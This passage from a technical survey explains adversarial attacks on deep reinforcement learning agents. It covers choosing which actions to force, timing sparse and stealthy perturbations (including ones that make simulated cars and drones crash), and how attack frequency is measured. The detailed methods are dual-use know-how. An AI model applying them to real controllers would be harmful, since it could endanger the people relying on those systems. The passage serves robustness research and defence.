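Even perfect Q-values can mislead an attacker who attacks more than once. Sun and colleagues proved this with small two-step games. The version of such a game below uses invented numbers and shows the agent's final score after each possible first move.

| First move | Attacker then stops | Attacker also forces the worst second move |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 8 |
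| Middle | 9 | −10 |
| Right | 5 | 4 |

The agent's Q-values for the first move are 10 for its best action, 9 for middle and 5 for right. An attacker with a single attack should force right, which lowers the agent's score by 5 points. An attacker with two attacks should force middle first. The agent loses only 1 point at first, but it ends up in a state where the second forced move drops its score to −10. Forcing the lowest-value action both times would leave it with 4 points.

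The Q-values miss this trap because they assume good play after the first move. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, and writing $s'$ for the next situation and $a'$ for the move made there, the two ways of valuing an action are

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big], \qquad Q^{-}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \min_{a'} Q^{-}(s',a')\big].$$

The agent learns $Q$. An attacker who controls every move needs $Q^-$, which here gives the first moves values of 8, −10 and 4.

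When an agent samples its moves, the damage also depends on which action loses probability. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, and the budget lets the attacker shift 10 percentage points of probability to the worst one. The agent loses 1 point on average if that probability comes from the best action, but only half a point if it comes from the middle one. An attack that only maximises the probability of the worst action scores both shifts equally.

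### A policy trained to lose

Li and colleagues' optimal attack action (O2A) policy is a way of learning $Q^-$, or at least the actions it would recommend. They kept the game's observations and actions but reversed the sign of the reward, so that the policy maximises

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^t\, r_{\text{adv}}(s_t, a'_t)\big], \qquad r_{\text{adv}}(s_t,a'_t) = -\,r(s_t,a'_t),$$

where $a'_t$ is the attack action and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. The policy outputs this action along with its probability, which Li and colleagues read as a sign of how important the action is. When the attack begins, the policy's choice becomes the target, and one of the gradient methods described earlier computes the perturbation.

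After 100 episodes of training, the policy's own score in Pong should tend to −21, the opposite of a normal agent's 21. This score is weak evidence that the policy has learned which single move would most harm a competent player, because a paddle that never moves also loses nearly every point.

The O2A policy is also trained as though it will make every move. In the attack itself, Li and colleagues intervened only at selected steps, and the victim played normally in between. In the table above, a policy trained to lose would choose middle. If no second attack followed, the agent would finish with 9 points, whereas forcing right would leave it with 5. The best action to force therefore depends on how soon the next attack comes, and neither $Q$ nor $Q^-$ accounts for that timing.

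Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs white-box access, and that the O2A policy is harder to train in games with more complex states and actions.

### Learning which targets work

Choosing which action to force is a reinforcement learning problem. At each step, the attacker observes the game, picks a target action and receives the negative of the victim's reward. Its choice also affects which situations come next. Because the victim's network is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment.

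An earlier method, SA-RL, uses reinforcement learning to choose the perturbation directly, which for an Atari agent means choosing 28,224 brightness changes at every step. Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), splits the task in two. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning which target to choose, and an "actor" computes the perturbation with the fast gradient sign method. Against a DQN playing Pong, the director has only six targets to choose from.

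For a victim that always takes its top-ranked action, one step of training goes as follows:

1. The director looks at the true observation $s$ and names a target action $t$.
2. The actor looks for a perturbation within the budget that maximises $\pi(t \mid s+\delta) - \max_{a \neq t} \pi(a \mid s+\delta)$.
3. The victim acts on the perturbed observation, and the game moves on.
4. The director receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed and updates its policy.

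The O2A policy plays the game itself during training, so every action it chooses is carried out. The director's target action is carried out only if the actor can force it, so the director also learns which targets the actor can't force at the given budget.

If the victim samples its moves, the director chooses a direction instead, such as "more down, less up", and the actor pushes the action probabilities as far that way as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one of the most damaging attacks pushes the probabilities to this limit, and that a perfect director and a perfect actor would together produce one of the most damaging attacks. In practice, both are imperfect because the director may settle on a mediocre policy and the actor takes only one gradient step.

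They attacked DQN agents on seven games at every step. The scores below are averages over 1,000 episodes.

| Game | No attack | Away from the best action | Lowest-value target | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
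| Alien | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 30 | 88 | 202 | 0 |

Trying to force the lowest-value action did less damage than pushing the agent away from its best action in six of the seven games, even though it used ten gradient steps and the other attack used one. The table doesn't show whether this was because the lowest-value action was a poor target or because the attack often failed to force it. The budget in Pong was 0.0002, a twentieth of a grey level, which may often have been too small to force the target action.

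PA-AD did the most damage in every row, though its lead was sometimes small. On Seaquest, a refined version of the untargeted attack left the victim with a score of 2,337, compared with 2,304 under PA-AD. PA-AD needs white-box access and 5 million frames of training for each victim, whereas the simpler attacks need no training.

Researchers still use learned attackers to test defences. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, for instance, freezes a defended agent and trains a DQN to attack its observations.

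### Luring the agent to a chosen screen

In Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack, the attacker wants the game to reach a particular state, represented by a screen image, after $H$ steps. No single action can be the target at every step, so the attacker plans a sequence of actions and forces the agent to take the first one.

The attacker first trains a video prediction model, which takes the current picture and a list of actions and predicts the picture that will follow. The model is trained on recorded play and requires no information about the victim. At each step of the attack, a planner draws 2,000 random sequences of $H$ actions and uses the model to predict the final picture each would produce. It keeps the 400 sequences whose predicted pictures are closest to the desired one and draws new sequences that resemble them. After several rounds, it selects the best sequence.

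The attacker targets the first action of that sequence and uses the Carlini–Wagner method to compute a perturbation meant to force it. After the victim acts, the attacker discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one from the resulting screen, whether or not the perturbation worked.

With six actions and 40 steps, there are about $10^{31}$ possible action sequences, and the planner examines only a tiny share of them. The search therefore depends on promising sequences having something in common.

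To create a test target, Lin and colleagues let the agent play up to a certain point, saved the game and took $H$ random actions. The resulting screen was the target. They then restored the saved game and attacked, starting from ten different points in an episode. An attempt succeeded if the final screen was within a set distance of the target. For horizons below 40 steps, the success rate was above 70 percent in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert, three of the five games tested.

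The attack did worse on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies appear at random. Lin and colleagues attribute this to less accurate video predictions. The same sequence of actions can lead to many different screens in these games, so a plan based on one predicted future may be wrong before the agent has carried it out. The goal picture probably also causes trouble, because it shows enemies where they were in one run. The attacker can steer the agent's submarine or helicopter to the right place, but the enemies may be somewhere else. Replanning at every step corrects the agent's position but gives no control over the enemies.

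These tests show that the attacker can steer the agent, but they give little evidence about how much harm it can do. The goals were places that random moves could reach, and nobody chose them for being dangerous. At short horizons the goal picture may also look much like the starting one, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often an unattacked agent would have ended up equally close. Pattanaik and colleagues objected that an attacker who wants to lower the score doesn't need a randomly chosen destination, because the victim's value function already contains information about bad sequences of actions.

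### Imposing a different reward

An attacker may want the agent to do something useful to the attacker, such as delivering goods to another address. CopyCAT, described earlier, does this by taking its targets from another trained agent. Tretschk and colleagues instead gave the attacker its own reward and let the attacker discover the behaviour.

In their version of Pong, the attacker earns a point whenever the ball hits the middle fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not the agent wins the rally. They placed a second network in front of the victim to take the observation and output a perturbation. They then trained the two networks together as a single DQN on the attacker's reward, updating only the added network's weights. The attacker never specifies a target action, because the same training determines both which action to force and the perturbation that forces it.

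They limited the perturbation to an L2 norm of about 2.8, or roughly 4 grey levels per value if the change is spread evenly. The change was visible, but they judged that it would not have hindered a human player. They attacked eight agents, of which three were ready-made by OpenAI and five they had trained themselves. Without an attack, each agent hit the middle about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, the agents hit it about as often as agents trained from scratch to do so.

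For comparison, Tretschk and colleagues tried an attacker with two separate parts. An agent trained to hit the middle chose the target action, and the fast gradient sign method tried to force it. On the OpenAI agents, even with the best perturbation size they found, this method forced the target action only 49 to 61 percent of the time, and the attack earned much less of the new reward than the joint network did. On their own agents, it succeeded 86 to 95 percent of the time, and the attack did about as well as the joint network. The targets came from the same source in both cases, so the weak point on the OpenAI agents was probably the one-step perturbation.

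Like SA-RL, the joint network has to produce a full-size perturbation, but it worked on Pong, where SA-RL had almost no effect. One likely reason is that the joint network was trained using the victim's gradients, whereas SA-RL treats the victim as a black box.

An attacker trained with reinforcement learning can also steer a victim by altering its actions instead of its observations, as in *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020). The attacker needs a working copy of the victim or a substitute for it.

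### Behaviour chosen by preference

Some goals are hard to write down as a reward. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins. An attacker who minimises the robot's reward will keep it away from the coins but won't make it walk into a bomb.

In RAT, a teacher compares pairs of short clips of behaviour and says which is closer to what the attacker wants. A reward model $\hat r$ learns from these labels. It predicts the probability that the teacher prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$ as

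$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat r(A)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}},$$

where $\hat r(A)$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip. If the sums differ by 2, the prediction is 88 percent.

Bai and colleagues use this reward to train an "intention policy", which represents how the attacker would like the victim to behave. A separate adversary network learns perturbations that bring the victim's action probabilities close to those of the intention policy. A third network gives more weight to situations that matter more for the attack. Bai and colleagues train all three at the same time.

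The victims were simulated robot arms, each skilled at one task, such as opening a drawer. In one set of eight tests, the attacker tried to make the arm move to a place far from its proper target. In the other, it tried to make the arm do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The attacker could change each number in the arm's observations by at most 0.1 (an L-infinity budget of 0.1). The table gives the average success rate for each set, calculated from the published results.

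| Attack | Wrong place | Opposite task |
|---|---|---|
| RAT, learned reward | 85% | 91% |
| SA-RL, learned reward | 13% | 14% |
| SA-RL, true reward | 63% | 24% |
| PA-AD, learned reward | 1% | 26% |
| PA-AD, true reward | 1% | 23% |

The true reward is the exact reward for the attacker's goal, which the simulator can supply. PA-AD, the strongest attack in the Atari comparison, almost never made the arm move to the wrong place. Bai and colleagues attribute the low success rates of PA-AD and SA-RL to their training data. Both train on what the victim does under attack, and a victim good at opening drawers may rarely come near the behaviour the attacker wants. RAT lets the intention policy take over partway through each training episode, so its data include that behaviour.

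Tests with parts of RAT removed support this explanation. In the wrong-place test against an arm trained to open a drawer, removing the intention policy reduced the attack's success rate from 99 to 22 percent. The rate fell to 68 percent when the intention policy no longer took over during training. Removing the weighting network had less effect, and in one of four tasks it slightly improved the result.

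A program with access to the true reward, not a person, compared the clips. It always answered correctly and supplied between 1,000 and 9,000 labels per task. The results show that an attacker can recover a goal from correct comparisons, but human labels would contain mistakes. In the same wrong-place test, the attack's success rate rose from 66 percent with 3,000 labels to 97 percent with 9,000.

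Attacks from 2026 target safety limits as well as particular behaviours. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) has only recordings of a robot doing its task safely, which may come from a different controller. The attacker learns a substitute policy and a model of the safety constraints from these recordings, and uses both to search for a perturbation at every step. The attack needs no gradients from the victim and no extra queries to it, so it assumes far less access than PA-AD.

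*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies teams of agents that must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. One of its comparison attacks maximises the predicted safety cost, and another maximises the predicted reward. Raising the reward can help an attacker if the agents earn the extra reward by taking risks they would normally avoid. A measure based only on lost reward would count such an attack as a failure.

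## When to attack

In Pong, a wrong move loses a point only while the ball is near the paddle, so an attacker who perturbs every step wastes most of the effort. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed needs to find the few steps when a forced action does harm.

### At most N attacks

Lin and colleagues wrote the timing problem as an optimisation. For each of the $L$ steps in an episode, the attacker chooses a perturbation $\delta_t$ and a switch $b_t$, which is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. With at most $N$ attacks allowed, the problem is

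$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{L} r_t\Big] \quad \text{such that the agent observes } s_t + b_t\delta_t, \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_t b_t \le N .$$

Finding an exact solution is infeasible for any game of realistic length. At each step the attacker either attacks or doesn't, so there is no gradient to follow from one set of attack times to a better one. A game of 1,250 steps has 780,625 ways to place two attacks and about 25 trillion ways to place five, not counting the choice of target actions. To compare them, the attacker would have to replay the game from the first attack onwards for each one. In a live game, the attacker must also decide whether to attack at each step without knowing what comes later.

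The harm done by a given set of attacks does have a simple form. Let $V(s)$ be the reward that the agent will still collect on average if the attacker leaves it alone from situation $s$ onwards. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the same figure if the agent first has to take action $a$. Forcing $a_t$ lowers the expected final score by $V(s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)$, while a step without an attack lowers it by nothing on average. The expected loss over the whole game is therefore

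$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t:\,b_t=1} \big(V(s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the $s_t$ are the situations that arise in the attacked game. In the two-step game from the previous section, forcing "middle" costs the agent 1 point, and forcing the worst second move costs it another 19, which takes the score from 10 to −10. A good attacker looks for steps where a single move matters a lot, and sometimes accepts a small gain early on to bring such a step about.

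The attacker doesn't know the true $V$ and $Q$, so every practical timing rule uses substitutes for them. Lin and colleagues decide first when to attack and then how, and most later work does the same.

### Attacking when the agent is confident

Lin and colleagues' strategically timed attack uses the agent's own confidence. They defined the preference gap as the probability of the most preferred action minus that of the least preferred one:

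$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s).$$

The attacker perturbs the observation only when $c(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$. The rationale is that if a well-trained agent spreads its probability evenly, all its actions are about equally good, but if it strongly prefers one action, missing that action should reduce its reward. For a DQN, a softmax at temperature 1 converts the Q-values into probabilities. The rule requires only one forward pass through the network, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024).

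The threshold controls the number of attacks only indirectly, so the attacker can't fix $N$ in advance. Lin and colleagues therefore tried many values of $\beta$ against DQN and A3C agents on five Atari games, and recorded the agent's reward at each resulting attack rate. On average, the attack lowered the reward as much as perturbing every step did, while perturbing 25 percent of the steps.

That figure is the lowest attack rate that worked in a search over thresholds, and an attacker who couldn't do trial runs would probably need a higher one. Lin and colleagues also didn't compare their rule with attacking randomly chosen steps at the same rate, so some of the reduction may only reflect that the every-step attack perturbs more steps than it needs to.

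Kos and Song provide part of the missing comparison. In their Pong attack, mentioned earlier, they attacked only when the agent's estimate of $V(s)$ for the unperturbed frame was above 1.4, because they wanted to disrupt the agent when it was close to scoring. This was far more effective than attacking at regular intervals with about as many perturbations.

This rule uses only $V$, whereas the damage depends on the difference between $V$ and $Q$. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, $V$ is high but no action can change the outcome. $V$ may be lower when the ball is heading for the agent's own paddle, even though one wrong move can then lose the point. Kos and Song tested the rule on one game with one training algorithm, so it is hard to say how often this matters.

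They also tried computing a new perturbation only at every tenth frame and reusing it for the frames in between. This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame and took less computation, but it still altered every frame the agent saw. Xiao, Peng and colleagues built a family of attacks on the same idea in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their "online sequential attacks" compute a perturbation from a few frames and apply it to later ones, so that the attacker can keep up with a running game.

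### The attack time selection function

Li and colleagues extended the preference gap with a second term. Their attack time selection (ATS) function is

$$C(s) = a\,(\pi_{\max} - \pi_{\min}) + b\,(\pi_{\max} - \bar\pi), \qquad a + b = 1,$$

where $\pi_{\max}$, $\pi_{\min}$ and $\bar\pi$ are the largest, smallest and average action probabilities. The attacker strikes when $C(s)$ exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues intended the first term to measure how strongly the agent prefers one action, and the second to measure how much the probabilities of all the actions differ. They set $a = b = 0.5$.

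| Action probabilities | Preference gap | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The average probability is 0.25 in both rows, so the second term is 0.45 in the first row and 0.25 in the second. $C$ separates the two cases more clearly than the preference gap does. This seems sensible because the agent in the second row has two equally good options.

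But the average of $n$ action probabilities is always $1/n$, because they add up to 1. The second term is therefore $\pi_{\max} - 1/n$, which depends only on the top probability and contains no information about how the others are spread. The probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 also give a $C$ of 0.375, although here the agent has a clear favourite. With equal weights, the function simplifies to

$$C = (\pi_{\max} - \pi_{\min}) + \frac{\pi_{\min}}{2} - \frac{1}{2n}.$$

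Since $\pi_{\min}$ lies between 0 and $1/n$, $C$ is at most $1/(2n)$ below the preference gap and never above it. With Pong's six actions, the difference is at most 0.083. When the agent has almost ruled out its least preferred action, a threshold on $C$ has the same effect as a slightly higher threshold on the preference gap.

Li and colleagues' full attack outscored the strategically timed attack in all 30 of their comparisons. But it also chose its target actions differently and cancelled attacks that had no lasting effect. The two timing functions are very similar, so these other changes, or a different choice of threshold, probably explain most of the improvement.

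Li and colleagues also chose equal weights without measuring which value of $a$ did the most damage to the agent. They settled on 0.5 by computing $C$ on Pong for eleven values of $a$ between 0 and 1 and comparing the distribution of results for each value with the distribution for all eleven together. A middle value may do best in this comparison simply because it resembles the mixture of all the others.

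### Thresholds and the scale of rewards

For a DQN, both timing functions depend on how the game counts points. Take the earlier Q-values of 2, 1 and 0.5 for up, stay and down, with a softmax at temperature 1:

| Value of one point | Q-values | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 20, 10, 5 | above 0.99 |

The agent faces the same decision in all three rows and would play the same way, but an attacker with a threshold of 0.3 would attack in the second and third rows and wait in the first. The softmax also flattens large differences, so a decision worth 15 points and one worth 150 can both have a preference gap close to 1.

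An attacker could avoid the flattening by using the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values, which is closer to the loss in the formula above. The right threshold would still vary with each game's scoring.

Li and colleagues set a separate threshold for each game at the bottom of the top 20 percent of $C$ values, from 0.016 in Pong to 0.13 in Breakout. Setting the threshold by rank largely removes the problem of scale, because changing the value of a point leaves the steps in roughly the same order. But Li and colleagues list only one threshold per game, although they attacked both DQN and A2C agents. An A2C agent's probabilities don't come from Q-values, so the same threshold could select a very different share of its steps.

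### Predicting the damage

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to estimate the damage itself. (They are a different group from the one that developed PA-AD.) In their critical point attack, the attacker first trains a model that takes a game state and an action and predicts the next state. At each step of the game, the attacker then does the following:

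1. Predict the state $M$ steps ahead if the agent plays undisturbed.
2. List every possible sequence of $N$ forced actions, and predict the state $M$ steps ahead for each. If $M$ is larger than $N$, the agent plays normally after the sequence ends.
3. Rate the danger of each predicted state with a function $T$, and compute $|T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})|$, the difference between the attacked and undisturbed outcomes.
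4. If the difference for some sequence exceeds a threshold $\Delta$, force that sequence. Otherwise, wait for the next step and start again.

The attacker has to design $T$ for each game. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, Sun and colleagues used the car's distance from the centre of the road. In Pong and Breakout, they multiplied the distance between ball and paddle by the probability that the ball was heading for the agent's side. They had also tried predicted reward, which doesn't have to be designed for each game, but the predictions became inaccurate over several steps.

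In the two Atari games, one forced action was not enough to make the paddle miss the ball, so they set both $N$ and $M$ to 2. Pong has six actions, which gives 36 two-action sequences to check. In TORCS they forced a single action, chosen from 200 steering angles, and looked three steps ahead because a bad turn takes a moment to affect the car. In one example, no angle was dangerous enough until step 64, when the model predicted that one would put the car in danger by step 67. An earlier check at step 36 had found none.

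The table shows how many steps each attack needed for a similar effect. It includes the antagonist attack, a second method by Sun and colleagues, which learns when to attack.

| Attack | Pong | Breakout | TORCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategically timed | 6 | 5 | about 80 |
| Antagonist | 3 | 3 | not reported |
| Critical point | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The Atari counts apparently refer to a single point or life. Sun and colleagues give the strategically timed attack's rate on Pong as 9 percent, so six attacks would span only about 67 steps. They also describe the antagonist's three steps as falling within "one life cycle". An attacker would then need to force at least 42 actions to make an agent lose a whole game of Pong 21 to 0. In TORCS, by contrast, one forced action can make the car crash.

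This precision requires a lot of preparation. Sun and colleagues trained the prediction model on about 20 million frames. For the Atari games, they had it predict the contents of the console's memory, because the screen image doesn't directly give the ball's position. Reading that memory gives the attacker information about the game that the agent doesn't have.

The attack still depends on a threshold, $\Delta$. It worked with $\Delta$ between 9 and 56 in Pong and between 23 and 43 in Breakout. Below these ranges, the attacker acts on weak opportunities, and above them, few steps qualify. The attacker also attacks at the first step that qualifies, without checking whether a later one would be better. On test drives in TORCS, the attack identified critical moments with 81.5 percent accuracy.

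Li and colleagues object that listing every action sequence takes too long. Two forced actions in Pong give 36 sequences, but five would give 7,776. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* estimates that running the attack takes one forward pass once the model is trained. This estimate looks too low, since the attacker needs a prediction for each step of each sequence.

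*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a later method for attacking teams of agents. A planner predicts the total drop in the team's Q-value from an attack starting at the present step and at each of the next few. The larger the predicted drop at the present step, the more likely the attacker is to start there. The attacker stops after a fixed number of attacks. This method comes close to the loss formula, and it lets the attacker wait when a better opportunity is near.

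### Straights and corners

The TORCS result shows that an agent's confidence can be a poor guide to when to attack. The preference gap can only be calculated for discrete actions, so Sun and colleagues trained an A3C agent to choose from a small set of steering positions. The strategically timed attack had to target about 80 of an episode's 400 steps to achieve the same effect as the critical point attack did with one.

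Sun and colleagues compared the two timing measures step by step along the same drive. Predicted danger was highest near a corner, between steps 105 and 135, where the car was unstable. The preference gap was highest on a straight, between steps 65 and 95. They explain that the agent earns more reward on straights because the reward rises with speed along the track. It therefore has a strong preference there, even though one wrong turn of the wheel does little harm.

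An agent's probabilities can be a poor guide to the stakes in other games too. If one action is always slightly better than the rest, training can push its probability close to 1, even though a different choice would barely reduce the agent's reward. The preference gap can also be modest when the stakes are high. For example, an agent driving a car towards an obstacle that it can pass on either side might give each side a probability of 50 percent and driving straight on zero. Its preference gap is then only 0.5, although forcing it straight on would cause a crash.

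In Pong and Breakout, the two measures rose and fell at similar times. These games reward the agent mainly for being in the right place when the ball arrives, so the agent strongly prefers one action at the same moments when a wrong action is dangerous. Results from such games may therefore overstate how well the preference gap identifies when to attack.

Driving seems particularly suited to infrequent attacks. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) reports that recent attacks on driving agents have matched continuous attacks using only a few well-timed perturbations. It concludes that a few critical states or time windows often account for most safety failures.

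### Learning when to attack

The antagonist attack removes the need to design a danger function. Sun and colleagues trained a second agent, the antagonist, whose policy takes the observation and returns a number $p_t$ and a target action $a'_t$. If $p_t$ is above 0.5 and fewer than $N$ attacks have taken place, the attacker perturbs the observation to make the victim take $a'_t$. Otherwise the victim plays normally. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's reward.

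Unlike Li and colleagues' O2A policy, the antagonist learns the timing and the target together, under the same limit that will apply in the real attack. On four simulated robots, it needed one attack to bring down Hopper, a one-legged robot, and two to five for the other three. In Pong and Breakout, it needed one more step than the critical point attack because it works without knowledge of the game.

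One weakness is that the antagonist's decision depends only on the observation, not on the number of attacks left. For a given observation, the decision is the same with one attack left as with five, even though an attacker with only one left should be more selective.

The limit also makes learning harder. An untrained antagonist that attacks at about half of all steps would use up its three attacks in about the first six steps of each episode and learn little about later opportunities. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), a study of attacks on driving agents, makes a similar objection to earlier methods that cap the number of attacks. Its attacker starts with guidance from experts trained on previous tasks.

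In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) objected that earlier timing rules rely on thresholds set by hand and ignore long-term effects. Their attacker is a DQN that chooses between two actions, "None" and "Attack". When it chooses "Attack", a standard method such as projected gradient descent computes the perturbation. They set no hard limit on the number of attacks, but the DQN's reward favours rare attacks, changes in the victim's actions and a low score for the victim.

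They tested the attacker on five Atari games, using a score that combines these three aims and has a maximum of 1. With projected gradient descent, the learned timing did best in every game. On Pong it scored 0.98, compared with 0.87 for the strategically timed attack and 0.81 for attacks spread evenly over the episode. With the one-step method, the strategically timed attack scored slightly higher than the learned timing on Pong, at 0.86 to 0.85. The comparison favours the learned attacker, because it was trained to maximise the same score used in the test.

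The learned timing doesn't transfer well between games. An attacker trained on Seaquest scored 0.81 there but only 0.04 on Pong, and one trained on Pong scored 0.48 on Seaquest. Training took up to 10 million steps, and an attacker would have to repeat it for each new game. Changing the perturbation method mattered less. On Seaquest, every combination of timing policy and perturbation method scored between 0.64 and 0.81.

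### Attacking when the choice hardly matters

Some attackers do the reverse and strike when the agent has little preference. Li, Pan and Cambria mention papers that, for the sake of stealth, attack only when the variance of the Q-values is low:

$$v(s) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_a \big(Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s)\big)^2 .$$

Here $\bar Q(s)$ is the average Q-value over the $n$ actions. (The formula in their paper lacks the square, and without it $v$ would always be zero.)

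Such attacks would plausibly be harder to notice for two reasons. First, the perturbation can be smaller. In the earlier example with 100 sensitive pixels, closing a gap of 2.0 between two actions took an $\varepsilon$ above 0.04, whereas a gap of 0.2 would take only 0.004. Second, the agent's behaviour looks less unusual, because the forced move is about as good as the one it would have made.

That also limits the damage. If the Q-values are accurate, each attack makes the agent lose at most the difference in Q-value between its best and worst actions. With ten attacks at steps where this difference is 0.1, the agent loses at most 1 point. The rule makes more sense for an attacker who wants to steer the agent somewhere, because an early move that loses little can lead to a situation where the next attack does much more damage, as "middle" did in the two-step game.

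The two rules suit different definitions of stealth. Attacking only when the stakes are high keeps the number of perturbations low, while attacking only when the stakes are low keeps each perturbation small and the agent's behaviour ordinary.

### Agents with memory

The Atari agents discussed so far receive only the four most recent frames as input, so a perturbed frame soon drops out of their observations. Many newer agents carry an internal summary of the game from step to step, and a perturbation can affect that summary long after the perturbed frame is gone.

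*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents of this kind, all related to Dreamer, on 20 simulated control tasks. It compared perturbing every frame, half of the sequence, and single frames at regular intervals. Early or frequent perturbations were especially harmful. Memory may be one reason, but an early attack also leaves more of the episode for errors to build up.

Memory may also protect an agent. *CIVA* (2026) describes an attack on similar agents that perturbs every frame from a chosen starting point, and lists "recurrent dilution" among the difficulties. This presumably means that clean frames in the agent's memory weaken the effect of a perturbed one. If so, an attack on one or two isolated steps may work less well against these agents than against the small Atari networks.

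Perturbing frames at regular intervals, such as every third frame, creates a pattern that is easy to detect, according to *ANNIE* (2025), which attacks robots that follow instructions. Its adaptive attack varies the interval and skips more frames as the robot gets closer to completing its action.

### Choosing where instead of when

An attacker can also perturb the observation at every step and save effort by concentrating on part of it. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces such an attack, STAR, for two simulated four-legged robots. Each robot observes a list of numbers describing its body and legs. STAR learns a mask that marks some of these numbers as critical. The attacker then changes each critical number by 75 percent of $\varepsilon$ and each of the others by 25 percent of $\varepsilon$.

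STAR lowered the reward by 33.9 percent on the Aliengo robot and by 45.4 percent on the ANYmal robot. The best of the other attacks, which had no such mask, lowered it by 28.4 and 38.2 percent. On Aliengo, STAR's lead was smaller than the variation between episodes.

STAR's mask concentrated on the robot's orientation and front legs, and the perturbations grew and shrank in a regular rhythm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this rhythm may follow the robot's steps. If so, STAR has also learned something about timing. Counting attacked time steps would not reveal this, because STAR attacks at every one.

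## Counting attacks: frequency and success rate

Suppose an attacker perturbs the observation at $N$ of an episode's $L$ steps, and $S$ of those attacks succeed. Then

$$\text{attack frequency} = \frac{N}{L}, \qquad \text{success rate} = \frac{S}{N}.$$

Li, Pan and Cambria define both ratios this way. The ratios are easy to compute but hard to compare between papers, because an attack can change $L$ by ending the game early, and researchers count different events as successes.

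### Short games and long games

Attack frequency, the share of a game's observations that are perturbed, can make an attack look less stealthy just because it worked quickly. For example, one attacker might perturb ten observations in a game that the agent loses at step 50, while another perturbs a hundred in a game that lasts 2,000 steps. The first attack has a frequency of 20 percent and the second 5 percent, but the first altered a tenth as many observations, so a detector that examines each observation had a tenth as many chances to catch it.

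The overall attack frequency also depends on how it is averaged. The mean of the two frequencies is 12.5 percent, but the attackers together perturbed 110 of 2,050 steps, or 5.4 percent. Lin and colleagues describe their attack rate as the average portion of an episode's steps, which suggests that they took the mean of the per-episode frequencies. This gives a short episode as much weight as a long one.

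The same problem appears in the simulation results of *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), where an attacker jams a small drone's control commands instead of altering its observations. While the channel is blocked, the motors repeat the last command they received. Against a standard controller, a learned attacker crashed the drone with 0.755 seconds of jamming on average, while a jammer with a fixed rhythm needed 1.994 seconds. But the learned attacker blocked 91 percent of the time steps before the crash and the fixed-rhythm jammer blocked 82 percent, so the slower attack looks better if attacks are compared only by frequency.

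Haroon and colleagues therefore use jamming time per crash as their main measure and the fraction as a secondary one. Jamming time also has a weakness, because they average it only over episodes that end in a crash, which leaves out failed attacks. On a simulated pendulum, the fixed-rhythm jammer averaged 1.4 seconds, but only over the 3 percent of episodes in which it succeeded. Studies that count attacks per success should also report the share of episodes in which the attack succeeded.

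The problem doesn't arise when every episode has the same length, as in the simulated robot tasks that Tekgul and colleagues used. When episode lengths vary, a paper can report the number of attacks as well as the percentage. *Sharpening the Spear*, for example, gives the average number of attacks on a driving agent alongside its collision rate.

Some researchers set the frequency in advance instead of measuring it afterwards. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), the attacker perturbs each observation with a fixed probability. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a set of robustness tests, includes attacks every 50 or 100 steps, which are frequencies of 2 and 1 percent. Under such rules, longer games contain more attacks, but the percentage of steps attacked stays about the same.

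Li, Pan and Cambria train their attacker to keep the frequency of its attacks low, but their formula rounds the frequency down to one decimal place. If the program does the same, every frequency below 10 percent counts as zero during training, and the attacker gains nothing by reducing its attacks from 9 percent of steps to 1 percent.

### Points, lives and whole games

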